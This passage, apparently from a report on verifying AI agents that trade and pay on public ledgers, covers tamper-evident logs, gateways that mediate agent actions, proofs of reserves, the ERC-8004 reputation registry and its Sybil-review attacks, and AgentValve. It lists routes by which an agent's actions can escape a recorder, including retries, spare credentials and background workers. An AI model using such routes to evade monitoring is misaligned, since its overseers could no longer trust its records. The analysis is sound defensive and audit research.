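Receipts can prove an omission more directly if the operator has also signed something. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes such a system for networks of computers whose owners don't trust each other. *AUDITA* (2026), which traces who caused harm among interacting AI agents, cites *PeerReview* as a direct predecessor.

Every computer in PeerReview keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Before sending a message, it logs the message and attaches a signed statement of the newest link in its chain. The recipient logs the message too and replies with a signed statement of its own. Each side now holds proof that the other logged the exchange. If the firm's agent sent a supplier an order this way and the firm later produced a log without the order, the supplier could prove to anyone that the firm had changed its log.

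Other computers act as witnesses. They collect these signed statements, fetch the log and replay it on a reference copy of the software. If the results differ, the witnesses have proof of a fault and the computer is "exposed". A computer that fails to answer is only "suspected", because the network may be slow, and it can clear itself by answering. Haeberlen and colleagues prove that no correct computer is ever exposed, and that whenever a fault affects a correct computer, at least one of the faulty computers involved is eventually exposed or permanently suspected.

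This requires each computer or at least one of its witnesses to be honest, which a few randomly chosen witnesses can make very likely. Suppose a tenth of the computers in a network of 1,000 are faulty, and each computer gets six witnesses at random. The chance that all six are faulty is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, so the chance that this happens to at least one of the 1,000 computers is about one in a thousand.

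PeerReview detects a fault only after the fault has affected a correct computer. If the agent sent members' details to a company that the firm secretly owns, the agent and the company could both leave the message out of their logs. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that a fault no correct computer can observe has little practical relevance. That is reasonable for a file server, but the cooperative would care a great deal about a leak even if no honest party had seen it. Haeberlen and colleagues also warn that accountability isn't enough where faults do damage that can't be undone. One of their examples is a cash machine dispensing money, which is much like a payment on a public ledger.

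The replay step suits AI agents poorly because it requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and a model's output is usually partly random. *AUDITA* records the random seed and a hash of the model, but these help only a witness who can run the same model, and many models are available only through their provider's servers. The exchange of signed statements, the part that would stop the firm from dropping an order to an honest supplier, still works because it needs no replay.

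### When every action must pass one point

Haeberlen and colleagues first describe a simpler design, FullReview, in which every message goes through one trusted party that shows it to everyone. This makes completeness easy to establish, but they call it unrealistic to assume such a party in a large network. The assumption is more realistic for a single agent.

Security engineers have called this principle complete mediation since the 1970s. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies it to agents and notes that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. "The agent" here includes the model, the code that drives it and every process that either starts. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists routes that designers tend to forget, such as retries, spare credentials and background workers, and stresses that adding a log entry doesn't close any of them. ZeroGate's own research interface doesn't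 meet the requirement if an attacker holds an access token.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed architecture for investigating AI agents, places recorders at five such points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if somebody removes entry 17, an investigator can see the gap between 16 and 18. Before the system starts, its operator publishes a list of the channels that the recorders cover and the known channels that they don't. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that went missing from evidence that nobody planned to collect.

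Numbering works only if the recorder faithfully records each action when it happens. A firm that runs its own recorder can leave out an action before it gets a number. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nothing can defeat a colluding recorder while one party controls everything. Records from other organizations can only contradict its false records.

The firm controls the server, so a gateway that records the agent's web traffic captures only what the server sends through it. The cooperative can get around this by making the action depend on something the firm doesn't have. For example, the cooperative could open accounts with suppliers in its own name and give the passwords only to the gateway, which would add them to each order as it passed through.

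| Action | What the action requires | Who must be honest | Remaining way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying from the agent's address | A place on the public ledger | Enough of the validators | A different address |
| Ordering through the cooperative's account | A password that only the gateway has | Whoever runs the gateway | An account in the firm's name |
| Calling the model through the cooperative's account | A reply from the model's supplier | The model's supplier | Another account, or a model on the firm's own server |
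| Passing on data the firm already has | Nothing beyond a network connection | Nobody is in a position to record it | Any connection |

The cooperative could run the gateway itself or hire a company with no ties to the firm. Whoever runs it has the passwords and could place orders too, so the cooperative should compare the gateway's records with the suppliers' statements.

*ZeroGate* recommends a test that the cooperative could adapt. With the gateway running, someone tries to reach a supplier directly from the agent's server, using the agent's credentials. They then switch the gateway off and check whether any other process can place an order. If an order goes through in either case, the gateway's record is incomplete. If no order goes through, the result is less conclusive, because the firm could have closed a hidden route for the day of the test.

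## What a public ledger shows and what it hides

The treasurer didn't need a password or the firm's help to reconcile the March report with the ledger. Any stranger could have downloaded the same 42 transfers and added them up to get 3,980. A claim is publicly auditable if anyone can check it from public data without permission.

### Checks open to anyone

Transparency is a weaker property than public auditability, because public data may not be enough to check a claim. If a treasurer keeps the list of approved suppliers private, for example, everyone can see the agent's payments, but a stranger can't tell whether they went to approved suppliers. Explainability concerns the agent's reasons for its purchases, and is independent of whether its payments are public. Giving access to a chosen auditor also differs from public auditability, because whoever grants the access can narrow or withdraw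 it, and everyone else has to rely on the auditor's word.

Payment-system researchers often use "auditability" for this last arrangement. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) describes it as a controlled relaxation of privacy, which usually gives auditors only limited access to transactions. Chatzigiannis, Baldimtsi and Chalkias, in *SoK*, review systems that regulators can audit. A product can therefore be "auditable" in this sense even if the public can check nothing.

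On an open ledger, anyone can work out the balance of any address at any past moment and list every transfer in or out, with its amount and its time to within a block (about 12 seconds on Ethereum). If a smart contract holds the money, they can also check its rules, because the compiled code is on the ledger and anyone can compare it with the author's published source code. Suppose the cooperative moved its money into a contract that caps payments at 200 a day. A stranger could read the limit and see whether any key can change it. At present the limit is only the firm's promise, so a stranger can add up each day's payments to check whether the firm has kept it, but can't tell whether the firm will keep it tomorrow.

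The public can therefore audit the claim about the daily limit for this address, but could audit the claim about approved suppliers only if the cooperative published the dated list and the suppliers' confirmations of their addresses.

Few people keep their own copy of a ledger. Most read it through a website called a block explorer, which could be wrong or out of date, so it is worth comparing two run by different companies.

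### Other addresses

The firm can create a second address quickly and for free. Nothing on the ledger connects it to the first unless money moves between them or the same people use both carelessly.

Addresses that the firm secretly owns are only a modest danger to the cooperative's deposit, because the cooperative pays into one address and everyone can see any transfer out of it. Kickbacks are harder to catch. If a supplier charges 85 and sends 10 of it to an address the firm secretly owns, the ledger shows both payments, but the second looks like any other payment by the supplier.

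Hidden addresses matter more when an operator advertises a track record. Suppose an operator runs ten trading agents from ten addresses, and each has an even chance of making money in any month. The chance that at least one of them makes money five months in a row is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{10} \approx 27\%.$$

An operator who trades from several addresses can disclose only the most profitable one, and every figure about it will be correct. Investors should give more weight to an address that the operator named before trading began, provided the operator didn't name others elsewhere.

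### Assets without debts

The agent's address held 6,020 at the end of March. If the agent had ordered 1,500 worth of computing time on credit, only 4,520 would have been free to spend, but the ledger would have looked the same. Debts appear on the ledger only if the borrower took them out through a contract on it.

Cryptocurrency exchanges face this problem on a large scale because they pool customers' coins. Many publish a "proof of reserves", which shows that the exchange controls certain addresses and how much they hold. In the *Investor Advisory* (2023), PCAOB staff warned that these reports are not audits and give no meaningful assurance. The checks apply to a single moment, and they probably don't cover what the exchange owes or whether it borrowed the coins for the check. Sometimes the exchange's own managers choose the procedures.

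To show that it is solvent, an exchange also needs a proof of liabilities. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes a well-known design that uses a Merkle tree with a customer's balance at each leaf. Every node above the leaves contains a hash and the sum of the balances beneath it, so the root contains the exchange's total debt to its customers. Leaving out a customer lowers that total, and if balances are private, the omitted customer is the only outsider who can notice.

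*LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if an exchange omits *k* customers and each checks with probability *p*, the chance that at least one finds out is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 100 omitted customers, that chance is 9.5% if one in a thousand checks and 99.4% if one in twenty does. These checking rates are assumed, not measured, and the higher one is the optimistic case for the simpler checking system the paper proposes.

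The formula also assumes that customers check independently. Mohamed and Karame point out that an exchange can guess who won't check, or make a deal with a customer. For example, it could ask Alice, a large customer, to let it record her balance as zero for the next proof, and promise to pay her first if there is a run. Alice risks little, because she can still complain that the exchange cheated her. Their remedy requires customers to sign every change to their balances, and outside auditors can verify the signatures. Alice would then have to sign the change to zero, so she could no longer claim that the exchange had cheated her.

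The cooperative would need such a proof if the firm kept 50 customers' money at one address. Customers could see the total balance, but not whether it covered what the firm owed to all of them. If each customer has a separate address, the ledger is better than a snapshot of reserves because it contains the whole history, including any loan taken out to inflate the balance for the snapshot and its repayment.

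### What the money bought

Suppose one of the March payments was 90 for a file of hourly weather data. The ledger does not record whether the file arrived or its temperatures were right.

Smart contracts have the same limitation, known as the oracle problem. A contract can use only data already on the ledger, so an outside system, called an oracle, has to supply facts about the rest of the world. According to Allen and colleagues, a common design has a committee of servers fetch the data separately and combine their answers, which works as long as fewer than a set share of them, such as a third, are dishonest.

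The agent can't prove delivery just by showing the file it downloaded. An ordinary encrypted web connection protects data with a key that the agent and the website share, so the agent could have forged the file. An oracle protocol called DECO prevents this by splitting the agent's key between the agent and the oracle until the agent has committed to the data it received. The agent can then prove that the file came from the supplier's website, or prove a single fact about the file and keep the rest private.

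Even a perfect oracle of this kind proves only where the data came from. If the supplier's website gives the wrong temperature, the oracle delivers that temperature with valid proof of its source. Allen and colleagues say this explicitly, although one of the survey's editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which sells oracle services. They suggest that a source's trustworthiness is often a good guide to how far its data can be trusted.

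The cooperative can learn more by checking a few days of the data against a nearby weather station, but a smart contract that holds the payment would still depend on someone to report the result honestly.

### Why the agent paid

The firm could attach a reason to each payment, such as "cheapest approved supplier". If the agent paid 85 when another approved supplier had quoted 60, that reason would be false, but the ledger would preserve it just as well as a true one. Allen and colleagues write that a ledger adds "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth" in such cases.

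A ledger can't distinguish human work from AI output, for example. Another program has to classify a picture before anyone records the label, and if that program is wrong, the error becomes permanent. A camera that signs its photographs doesn't solve the problem, because someone can photograph an AI-generated image on a good screen and the camera will attach valid credentials to the result.

The survey applies the same reasoning to records of AI decisions. An entry recording that a certain model received a certain prompt and gave a certain answer doesn't prove that the model ran. Other methods can prove that it ran, but they wouldn't show whether its judgement was good.

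### Whether an agent paid at all

The ledger doesn't show who or what used the agent's key. This matters little to the treasurer but a great deal to people who invest in an agent because it supposedly trades by itself.

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, tried to find out how many such agents really do. They started with more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects tagged as AI and kept the 1,035 that ran on public ledgers, were mainly for investment and claimed to use AI. They chose ten of these for close study, favouring large projects while covering a range of strategies, funding sources and degrees of openness.

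Of the ten agents the researchers examined, only three actively traded pooled funds, two put money into passive strategies such as lending and staking, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four had public ledger addresses, but even for these the researchers could not verify that software had executed the transactions without a person signing or stepping in. The code of ElizaOS, a popular framework for building such agents, is public, but outsiders can't inspect how a particular agent built on it is set up.

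Core developers gave similar accounts in interviews. The ElizaOS team said language models could not trade well without human insight. The team at Virtuals Protocol, a platform where more than 17,000 agents had launched by September 2025, said few of them were advanced. Models have improved since then, so the remark about trading skill may be out of date, but the problem of verification remains however good the model is.

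A separate analysis covered the treasuries of 11 projects on the Solana ledger, only some of which are among the ten. Each project had issued its own token, and 925,323 wallets had held at least one of these tokens. By the end of February 2026, these holders had lost \$191.7 million in total, while the treasuries had gained \$34.3 million, mostly unrealized. About 62% of the wallets had lost money. The top 1% of the wallets that gained (2,590 wallets) took 81.4% of the gains. The paper gives two figures for the holders' combined gains at the peak, \$2.4 billion and \$3.85 billion, and doesn't reconcile them.

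A token is often not a claim on the treasury, so its holders and the treasury can fare very differently. The Eliza project's token peaked at a market value of \$2.7 billion, while the project's treasury managed at most \$23 million, so buyers were mostly betting on what later buyers would pay.

The total loss is not very representative because most of it comes from one project. Multiplying each project's average result by its number of holders attributes about \$166 million of the \$191.7 million to Aiccelerate DAO, which had about 1% of the wallets. The method may also distort results for wallets with large balances. Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily changes in balances and counted any increase as a purchase at that day's price, so a founder who received free tokens would appear to have bought them and then lost a large sum. The share of wallets that lost money is less affected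 by a few very large accounts.

Yu and colleagues say their ten projects are not a statistically representative sample. The performance data covers a single boom and bust, and only projects with known treasury addresses. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and Amy Zhao works at Ava Labs, a blockchain software developer. These ties would give them a reason to flatter the industry, which makes the poor results they report more credible. Their more favorable conclusion, that the market is immature rather than flawed by design, calls for more caution.

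Hygentra, a company that sells trading agents, objects that the study measured a market in tokens rather than any agent's skill. This is a fair criticism of the loss figures, but it doesn't affect the finding about autonomy. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's own evidence, a published file of 2,627 trades by four agents, with a hash that makes later changes detectable. Anyone can recompute the main statistics from the file. But 82% of the trades were simulated, and neither checking the hash nor recomputing the statistics can show that the company recorded every trade.

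### The price of openness

A trading agent that anyone can predict is also one that anyone can exploit. Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 tokens and 10,000 dollars, and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays at 10 million. Ignoring fees, an agent that buys 100 tokens pays

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{900} - 10{,}000 \approx 1{,}111.$$

In a sandwich attack, a faster trader who knows the order is coming can buy 50 tokens first, for 526. The agent's 100 tokens then cost 1,238. The trader sells the 50 tokens back for 654, and the profit of about 127 is exactly what the agent overpaid.

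*The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice this creates for algorithms that invest on behalf of a group. It calls an algorithm transparent if outsiders can predict its trades, a stronger condition than publishing them afterwards. An agent can defend itself by setting a maximum price, so that its order fails if an attacker pushes the price up first. In a single encounter, this defence costs the agent nothing. But if they meet repeatedly, the attacker can threaten to block every future order unless the agent sets a higher limit and gives up part of its profit. Blocking orders also costs the attacker money, so the paper's proof requires the attacker to commit to the threat in advance.

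Keeping the strategy secret protects it from outsiders but exposes investors to insiders, who can carry out the same attack or sell the information. Fábrega and colleagues prove that an insider can have this advantage only if the algorithm is at least partly private. A private algorithm doesn't always give insiders an advantage, because some secrets are useless for trading.

One simulation gave an agent perfect foresight and ran it on real market data from June 2024 to July 2025. In one run, a rival who copied the agent's trades one block ahead took nearly all the profit the agent would have made. In another, sandwich attacks cut the profit by 27.6%. When the strategy was private but an insider leaked only whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, the profit fell by 17.8%. Trades too small to move the price were safe because the fees for attacking them exceeded the gain. The exact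 percentages mean little for real agents, which cannot see the future, but the leak shows that an attacker can cut an agent's profit by knowing only the direction of its next trade.

Yu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the CoinAlg study, take its result to mean that agents with public addresses are structurally vulnerable to such attacks. That claim goes further than the theorem, because a public history helps an attacker only if past trades reveal future ones, as they might for an agent that buys the same token every Monday.

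The cooperative's agent pays quoted prices for data, so sandwich attacks can't affect it. But its suppliers can see its payments, so a supplier that has been quoting 60 can see that the agent paid 85 elsewhere and raise its next quote. Members could also lose privacy if the agent refunded their expenses, because anyone who learned which address belonged to a member could see every other payment to and from that address.

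### Selective disclosure

Designers have responded with systems that hide payments from the public and reveal chosen facts to chosen people. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Digital Payments* (Auer, Böhme and colleagues, 2025) classifies such designs partly by whether privacy depends on institutions, such as a bank that promises not to misuse its records, or on technology, such as encryption that the bank can't undo.

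In *SilentLedger* (2025), authorized auditors can recover names and amounts from ledger data without the users' cooperation, but other readers can't. *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (2026) proposes keeping selected evidence for supervisors, but not a full history of who paid whom. Other systems give each user an allowance for private spending and require disclosure or an auditor's involvement once it runs out. That would suit agents that make thousands of tiny payments and a few large ones.

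A zero-knowledge proof is cryptographic evidence that lets the public check that a statement is true without an auditor and without learning anything else. The firm could, for example, prove that its agent never spent more than 200 in a day while keeping the individual payments secret. The proof would have to cover every payment from the account, and it would establish only the claim that the firm had chosen to prove.

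| Question about March | Open ledger | Hidden payments, one auditor with access | Hidden payments, public proof of the daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent stay within 200 a day? | Anyone can check | Only the auditor can check | Anyone can check |
| Did the firm's report leave out a payment? | Anyone with the report can check | Only the auditor can check | No outsider can check |
| Did holders of the agent's token lose money? | Anyone can estimate it | Only an auditor with access to their accounts can | No outsider can check |

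Secrecy also makes it harder to discover problems that nobody thought to look for. Yu and colleagues could calculate holders' losses without permission from the 11 projects because the balances were public. Proofs of liabilities have the same weakness, since they hide customers' balances and each customer must therefore check alone for omissions.

The cooperative would lose little by hiding its payments, as long as the treasurer had an auditor's access that the firm couldn't revoke. But a stranger deciding whether to lend to the agent would have to rely on the treasurer's word or on whatever the firm chose to prove.

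## Identity and reputation on a ledger

A stranger thinking of lending to the cooperative's agent might look up its name and read its reviews before asking the treasurer anything. The public standard ERC-8004 has made this possible since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent under it, and almost anyone can review one. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a count of more than 550,000 registrations by October 2026. Whether a good score justifies sending money depends on who wrote the reviews and which parts of the agent behind the name have stayed the same.

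### What can change behind a name

"The agent we dealt with last month" could mean whoever controls a certain private key, a persistent identifier (such as a registration number) that keeps its history when the keys change, a known legal person whom a customer could sue, or the model whose decisions earned the reviews. The cooperative has had no reason to distinguish these, because one firm with a known name holds the key and runs the model.

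Suppose the firm registers the agent under ERC-8004, the agent collects 200 good reviews, and the firm then sells the registration, which is a transferable token. The buyer gets the registration number and all 200 reviews, while the firm keeps the old private key and any money at the old address. The registry clears the agent's payment address, and the new owner must prove control of an address to register it. The buyer may run a different model or live somewhere the cooperative could not sue. Quicknode (2026), a company that provides access to public ledgers, warns that people often confuse the token's owner with the address the agent acts from.

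The ledger records the transfer, so a careful customer could ignore all earlier reviews. Such transfers are common. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 registrations changed hands within about two weeks. But many transfers are probably not sales. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) found that one account on Base registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

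Control of an agent can also change without a transfer of its registration. The firm could give someone a copy of the key, or its shareholders could sell the company. A proposed extension, Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, ties a registration to another token, so that whoever buys that token controls the agent while the ERC-8004 ownership record stays the same. A customer would then have to check the other token's history too.

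If the firm running an agent replaces its language model, the ledger does not record the change. A software developer raised this in the *ERC-8004* thread on the forum Ethereum Magicians, calling it a big gap that the model is not part of an agent's registered identity. The reply was that services that depend on a particular model should have someone rerun the work or use hardware attestation, and that others could rely on reputation. But reputation is less reliable after a replacement, because the existing reviews describe the old model.

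| | After the registration is sold | After the model is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number and reviews | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Key that controls the payment address | Usually new | Unchanged |
| Legal person responsible | New, and usually not named on the ledger | Unchanged |
| Model | Possibly new | New |

### How ERC-8004 works

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorize each reviewer in advance. The contracts that went live dropped both rules. As Xiong and colleagues describe the deployed version, it works like this:

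1. **Registration.** The owner calls a contract called the identity registry, which issues a token with the next free number. The ledger stores the number, the owner, the payment address and a link. The link leads to a file with the agent's name, description and services. The owner can change the link or leave it empty, and if the file is on an ordinary website, its contents can change without leaving a trace on the ledger.
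2. **Review.** Any address except the agent's owner and authorized operators can submit a review to the reputation registry. The contract stores a number and two labels that the reviewer makes up, such as "quality" or "uptime". A linked file can hold details, including proof of payment. The link and the file's hash appear in the ledger's event history, but other contracts can't read them there. A reviewer can withdraw a review, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it.
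3. **Scoring.** The registry doesn't keep an official score. A customer gives it a list of reviewers and, optionally, labels, and it returns the average of the matching reviews.
4. **Validation.** In the draft, the owner asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. The ledger stores the answer, the validator's address and a hash of the request, and the evidence stays in linked files.

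The validation registry was not in real use by mid-2026, so in practice an agent's record consisted of its registration and its reviews. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), updated in late April, lists the registry only on test networks. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on the three ledgers they studied. 0G Labs (2026) deployed only the standard's identity and reputation contracts on its own ledger, and in July it described the standard as still a draft.

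The draft standard states that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. It also warns that reviews remain open to Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities to pose as independent reviewers.

### Registrations and reviews up to May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the contracts to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents.

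| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no reviews left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

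Most registrations are placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but many were copies. A single description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", covered 49,187 agents, almost all on that ledger. The second row counts agents whose files declared a service, although the abstract calls these services live, so the share of agents that a customer could have hired was probably lower.

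According to Liu's data, people registered the first 10,000 Ethereum agents within 7.7 hours, and ten owners held 51.4% of them. Of the 2,144 agents with a link, only 72 had a file that software could read.

A more basic problem than fake reviews is that the scores don't all measure the same thing. On Base, 2,946 reviews labelled "trade" all have the value 0, while those labelled "revenues" average about 1,640. Filtering by label only partly helps, because even under the label "review", some reviewers appear to score out of 5 and others out of 100. Among 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, average scores on the two chains had almost no correlation (0.05). Part of the reason is that nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate.

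There is also little evidence that the reviewers were customers. On each ledger, between 98.7% and 100% of reviews had no payment proof or reference to a task. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever sent USDC by the method x402 payments use.

### How sure the Sybil finding is

Every new address needs some of the ledger's own currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that funder, and so on back to a root. They treated reviewers with the same root as one suspected group, even if they were on different ledgers. They ignored funding from smart contracts, since many unrelated people may use the same contract.

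Cryptocurrency exchanges cause a similar problem. An exchange may pay out thousands of customers' withdrawals from one ordinary address, so two strangers who bought currency at the same exchange could appear to be a group. Xiong and colleagues do not describe any step that removes exchanges' addresses, so some flagged reviewers may be innocent. The method would also miss an attacker who funds each reviewer from a different source or funds them all through a smart contract.

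The behavior of some groups of reviewers is much stronger evidence. On Base, a single operator funded 80 addresses through one contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all reviews on that chain. Independent customers are unlikely to have produced either pattern.

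Coordinated reviews may still be honest, though. In Liu's data, one address wrote 65.8% of the early reviews on Ethereum, almost all about whether agents were online or trustworthy, and Liu attributes such reviews to automated monitoring. Among agents that still had some reviews after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged reviews had raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11.0 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by 9.1. Someone trying to promote agents on BNB Smart Chain would be unlikely to lower their scores.

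It is unclear whether even the reviews with payment proofs are genuine. On Base, 92.6% of these reviews came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs mean little, because reviewers fill them in themselves and the contract doesn't check them. But 669 of the proofs on Base contained a payment code that matched a real transfer, and all but one of those transfers went to the same escrow contract. These reviewers may have been paying accomplices, or they may have been ordinary users whose addresses one platform had funded.

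There is strong evidence that most reviews on Base and BNB Smart Chain don't come from independent customers, but weaker evidence on how many are fraudulent. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to pay an agent, because 50 reviews that aren't independent don't amount to 50 separate opinions, whether or not they are fraudulent.

### The price of a good score

Submitting a review costs only the ledger's fee, at the median \$0.0027 on Base, \$0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and \$0.055 on Ethereum. Suppose the cooperative wants to prepay \$500 for computing time and accepts any seller with an average of at least 90. A dishonest seller has four reviews that average 80. If the maximum score is 100, the number of perfect reviews it needs to lift *n* reviews from an average of *m* to a target *τ* is

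$$k = \frac{n(\tau - m)}{100 - \tau} = \frac{4 \times 10}{10} = 4,$$

rounded up where necessary. On Base, four reviews cost about 1.1 cents. The fraud would break even if only one attempt in 46,000 brought in a \$500 payment. Setting up four new addresses costs a little more, but even if that made each review a hundred times as expensive, the total would be \$1.08.

The deployed contract doesn't limit scores to 100, so a single review of 130 would have the same effect. One review can also ruin a competitor's average. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

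Both attacks work only on customers who average all the reviews, which the standard advises against. A customer that counts only reviews from reviewers it already trusts is safe from both attacks. But the cooperative, looking for a new supplier, may not know any of the reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues say the services meant to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

Few registered agents so far handle payments as large as \$500. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments, the median total received was \$0.70 and the mean was \$16.74. These figures leave out escrow payments, so an individual agent may have received more than its recorded total, and the true median and mean could be higher or lower. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that anyone had lost money by relying on a false score. Fake reviews are still a danger because one costs the same whether the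 victim then pays ten cents or \$500.

### Requiring payments and limiting reviewers

Xiong and colleagues propose, among other remedies, accepting a review only if it refers to a real payment. The contract would have to check that the reviewer paid the agent's registered address before writing the review. That would stop the cheapest fakes, but a seller could still pay itself from other addresses it owns and keep the money.

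Self-payment is expensive only if someone else keeps part of each payment. Suppose an escrow service takes 5% and customers weigh reviews by the amount paid. A seller can fake \$10,000 of sales by making 20 payments of \$500 to itself, losing \$25 each time, or \$500 in all. If the seller can then steal \$500 from each customer, cheating one customer recovers the fees and cheating a second makes a profit. Honest sellers also have to pay the 5%.

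Matching payments to agents is also difficult. Several agents can share one payment address, and an escrow contract mixes its users' money. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion describes a company whose custodian signs both its agents' payments and their reviews. The payment history builds up under the custodian's key, so the company would lose that history if it changed custodians.

A single reviewer can also distort an agent's score. On Base, one reviewer had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. Counting each reviewer once would stop repeat reviews from adding weight, and using the median instead of the mean would stop one extreme value from deciding the score. To control the median, an attacker needs about as many reviews as all the honest reviewers combined. That is difficult when an agent has 1,552 honest reviews, but the average reviewed agent has between two and seven.

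An attacker can also evade a per-address limit by creating more addresses. Xiong and colleagues suggest setting one limit for all addresses funded by the same source. This would be harder to evade, but it would treat all customers of an exchange as one person unless the system recognized exchanges. They did not build or test any of these remedies.

### AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues limit how much money fake identities can put at risk instead of trying to detect them. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others. A buyer can pay a seller only through a chain of participants who trust one another, and the payment cannot exceed the amount of trust available along that chain.

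Suppose the cooperative trusts supplier A with 300 and supplier B with 200. A trusts a dishonest seller with 50, B trusts it with 30, and no other honest participant trusts it at all. The cooperative can then pay the dishonest seller at most 80, however good its reviews are. The seller can invent 10,000 customers who each trust it with a million, but the only links from honest participants to the seller's side still carry 80. In general, if $F$ is the most that all honest buyers together could lose at a given moment, and $c(h,a)$ is the trust that honest participant $h$ extends to dishonest participant $a$, then

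$$F \le \sum_{h,\,a} c(h,a).$$

A payment goes through these steps:

1. The buyer's software finds one or more chains to the seller, usually with help from a search service. The service doesn't have to be honest, because the contract checks the result.
2. The contract checks that every link has enough unused trust, sends the money to the seller, and reserves the same amount of trust on each link so that no other payment can use it.
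3. The buyer reports on the service. A good report frees the reserved trust and adds the amount of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the seller. A bad report destroys the reserved trust. If there is no report by the deadline, the trust becomes available again.

The seller has the money from the second step on, so a negative report protects later buyers but doesn't get the first buyer a refund.

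A new seller has no links, so it can buy some from TrustRoots, which are participants that the system assumes to be honest. The fee is non-refundable and equals the trust it buys. A fraudster who wants to steal \$500 using purchased trust therefore has to pay \$500 first.

A dishonest buyer could destroy trust between honest participants by buying from honest sellers and then filing false complaints. Zhang and colleagues prove that if chains can have at most six links, buyers who have paid honest sellers \$100 can destroy at most \$500 of this trust.

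In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed constant, but it grew 10,000-fold under two rules based on total reviews or total sales. This follows from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly. The more informative tests measured how many payments the system would allow. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from about six months of Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. For 44% of the payments they tried, the network couldn't carry the amount by any route. The system allowed half of all payments when it could use up to eight chains per payment, each with up to ten links. In an artificial network of 8,192 participants with six links each, it allowed 99% with only two chains of up to eight links. Whether real markets will become that well connected is unknown.

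At the Ethereum prices Zhang and colleagues used, a payment over one direct link costs about \$0.04 to \$0.21 in fees, and the most complex route they tested would cost roughly \$0.67 to \$3.36. These fees are a cheap way to protect a \$500 payment, but even the lowest is more than a quarter of a typical 14-cent agent payment.

The guarantee assumes that the TrustRoots are honest and that buyers notice and report bad service in time. If the cooperative bought weather data with subtle errors and never complained, the seller's trust would become available again and the seller could cheat the next customer. Good reports also raise the limit, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it applies to one moment and excludes earlier losses, so it doesn't cap what a fraudster can take over a year.

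### Good behavior until the stakes rise

Suppose all the remedies work, so that every review is honest, comes from a separate customer and refers to a real payment. A seller makes 300 sales of data at ten cents each, for a total of \$30, delivers every time and gets 300 perfect reviews. It then offers computing time for \$500 in advance, with delivery in a week. Twenty customers pay before any of them has reason to complain, and the seller disappears with \$10,000.

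The reviews were all accurate, but they showed how the seller behaved when it could gain ten cents by cheating. They are little evidence of how it would behave when it could gain \$500. The earlier bound of 1% after 300 proper payments doesn't apply here, because the chance of cheating depends on the amount.

Bad reviews punish a seller that wants to keep its name, but one that plans to cheat can register again for a small fee or buy a registration that already has good reviews. Customers could protect themselves by refusing to deal with newcomers, but that would also shut out honest ones. Customers can suffer the same loss even if the seller never planned to cheat, when an intruder steals a reputable agent's key or its operator installs a worse model.

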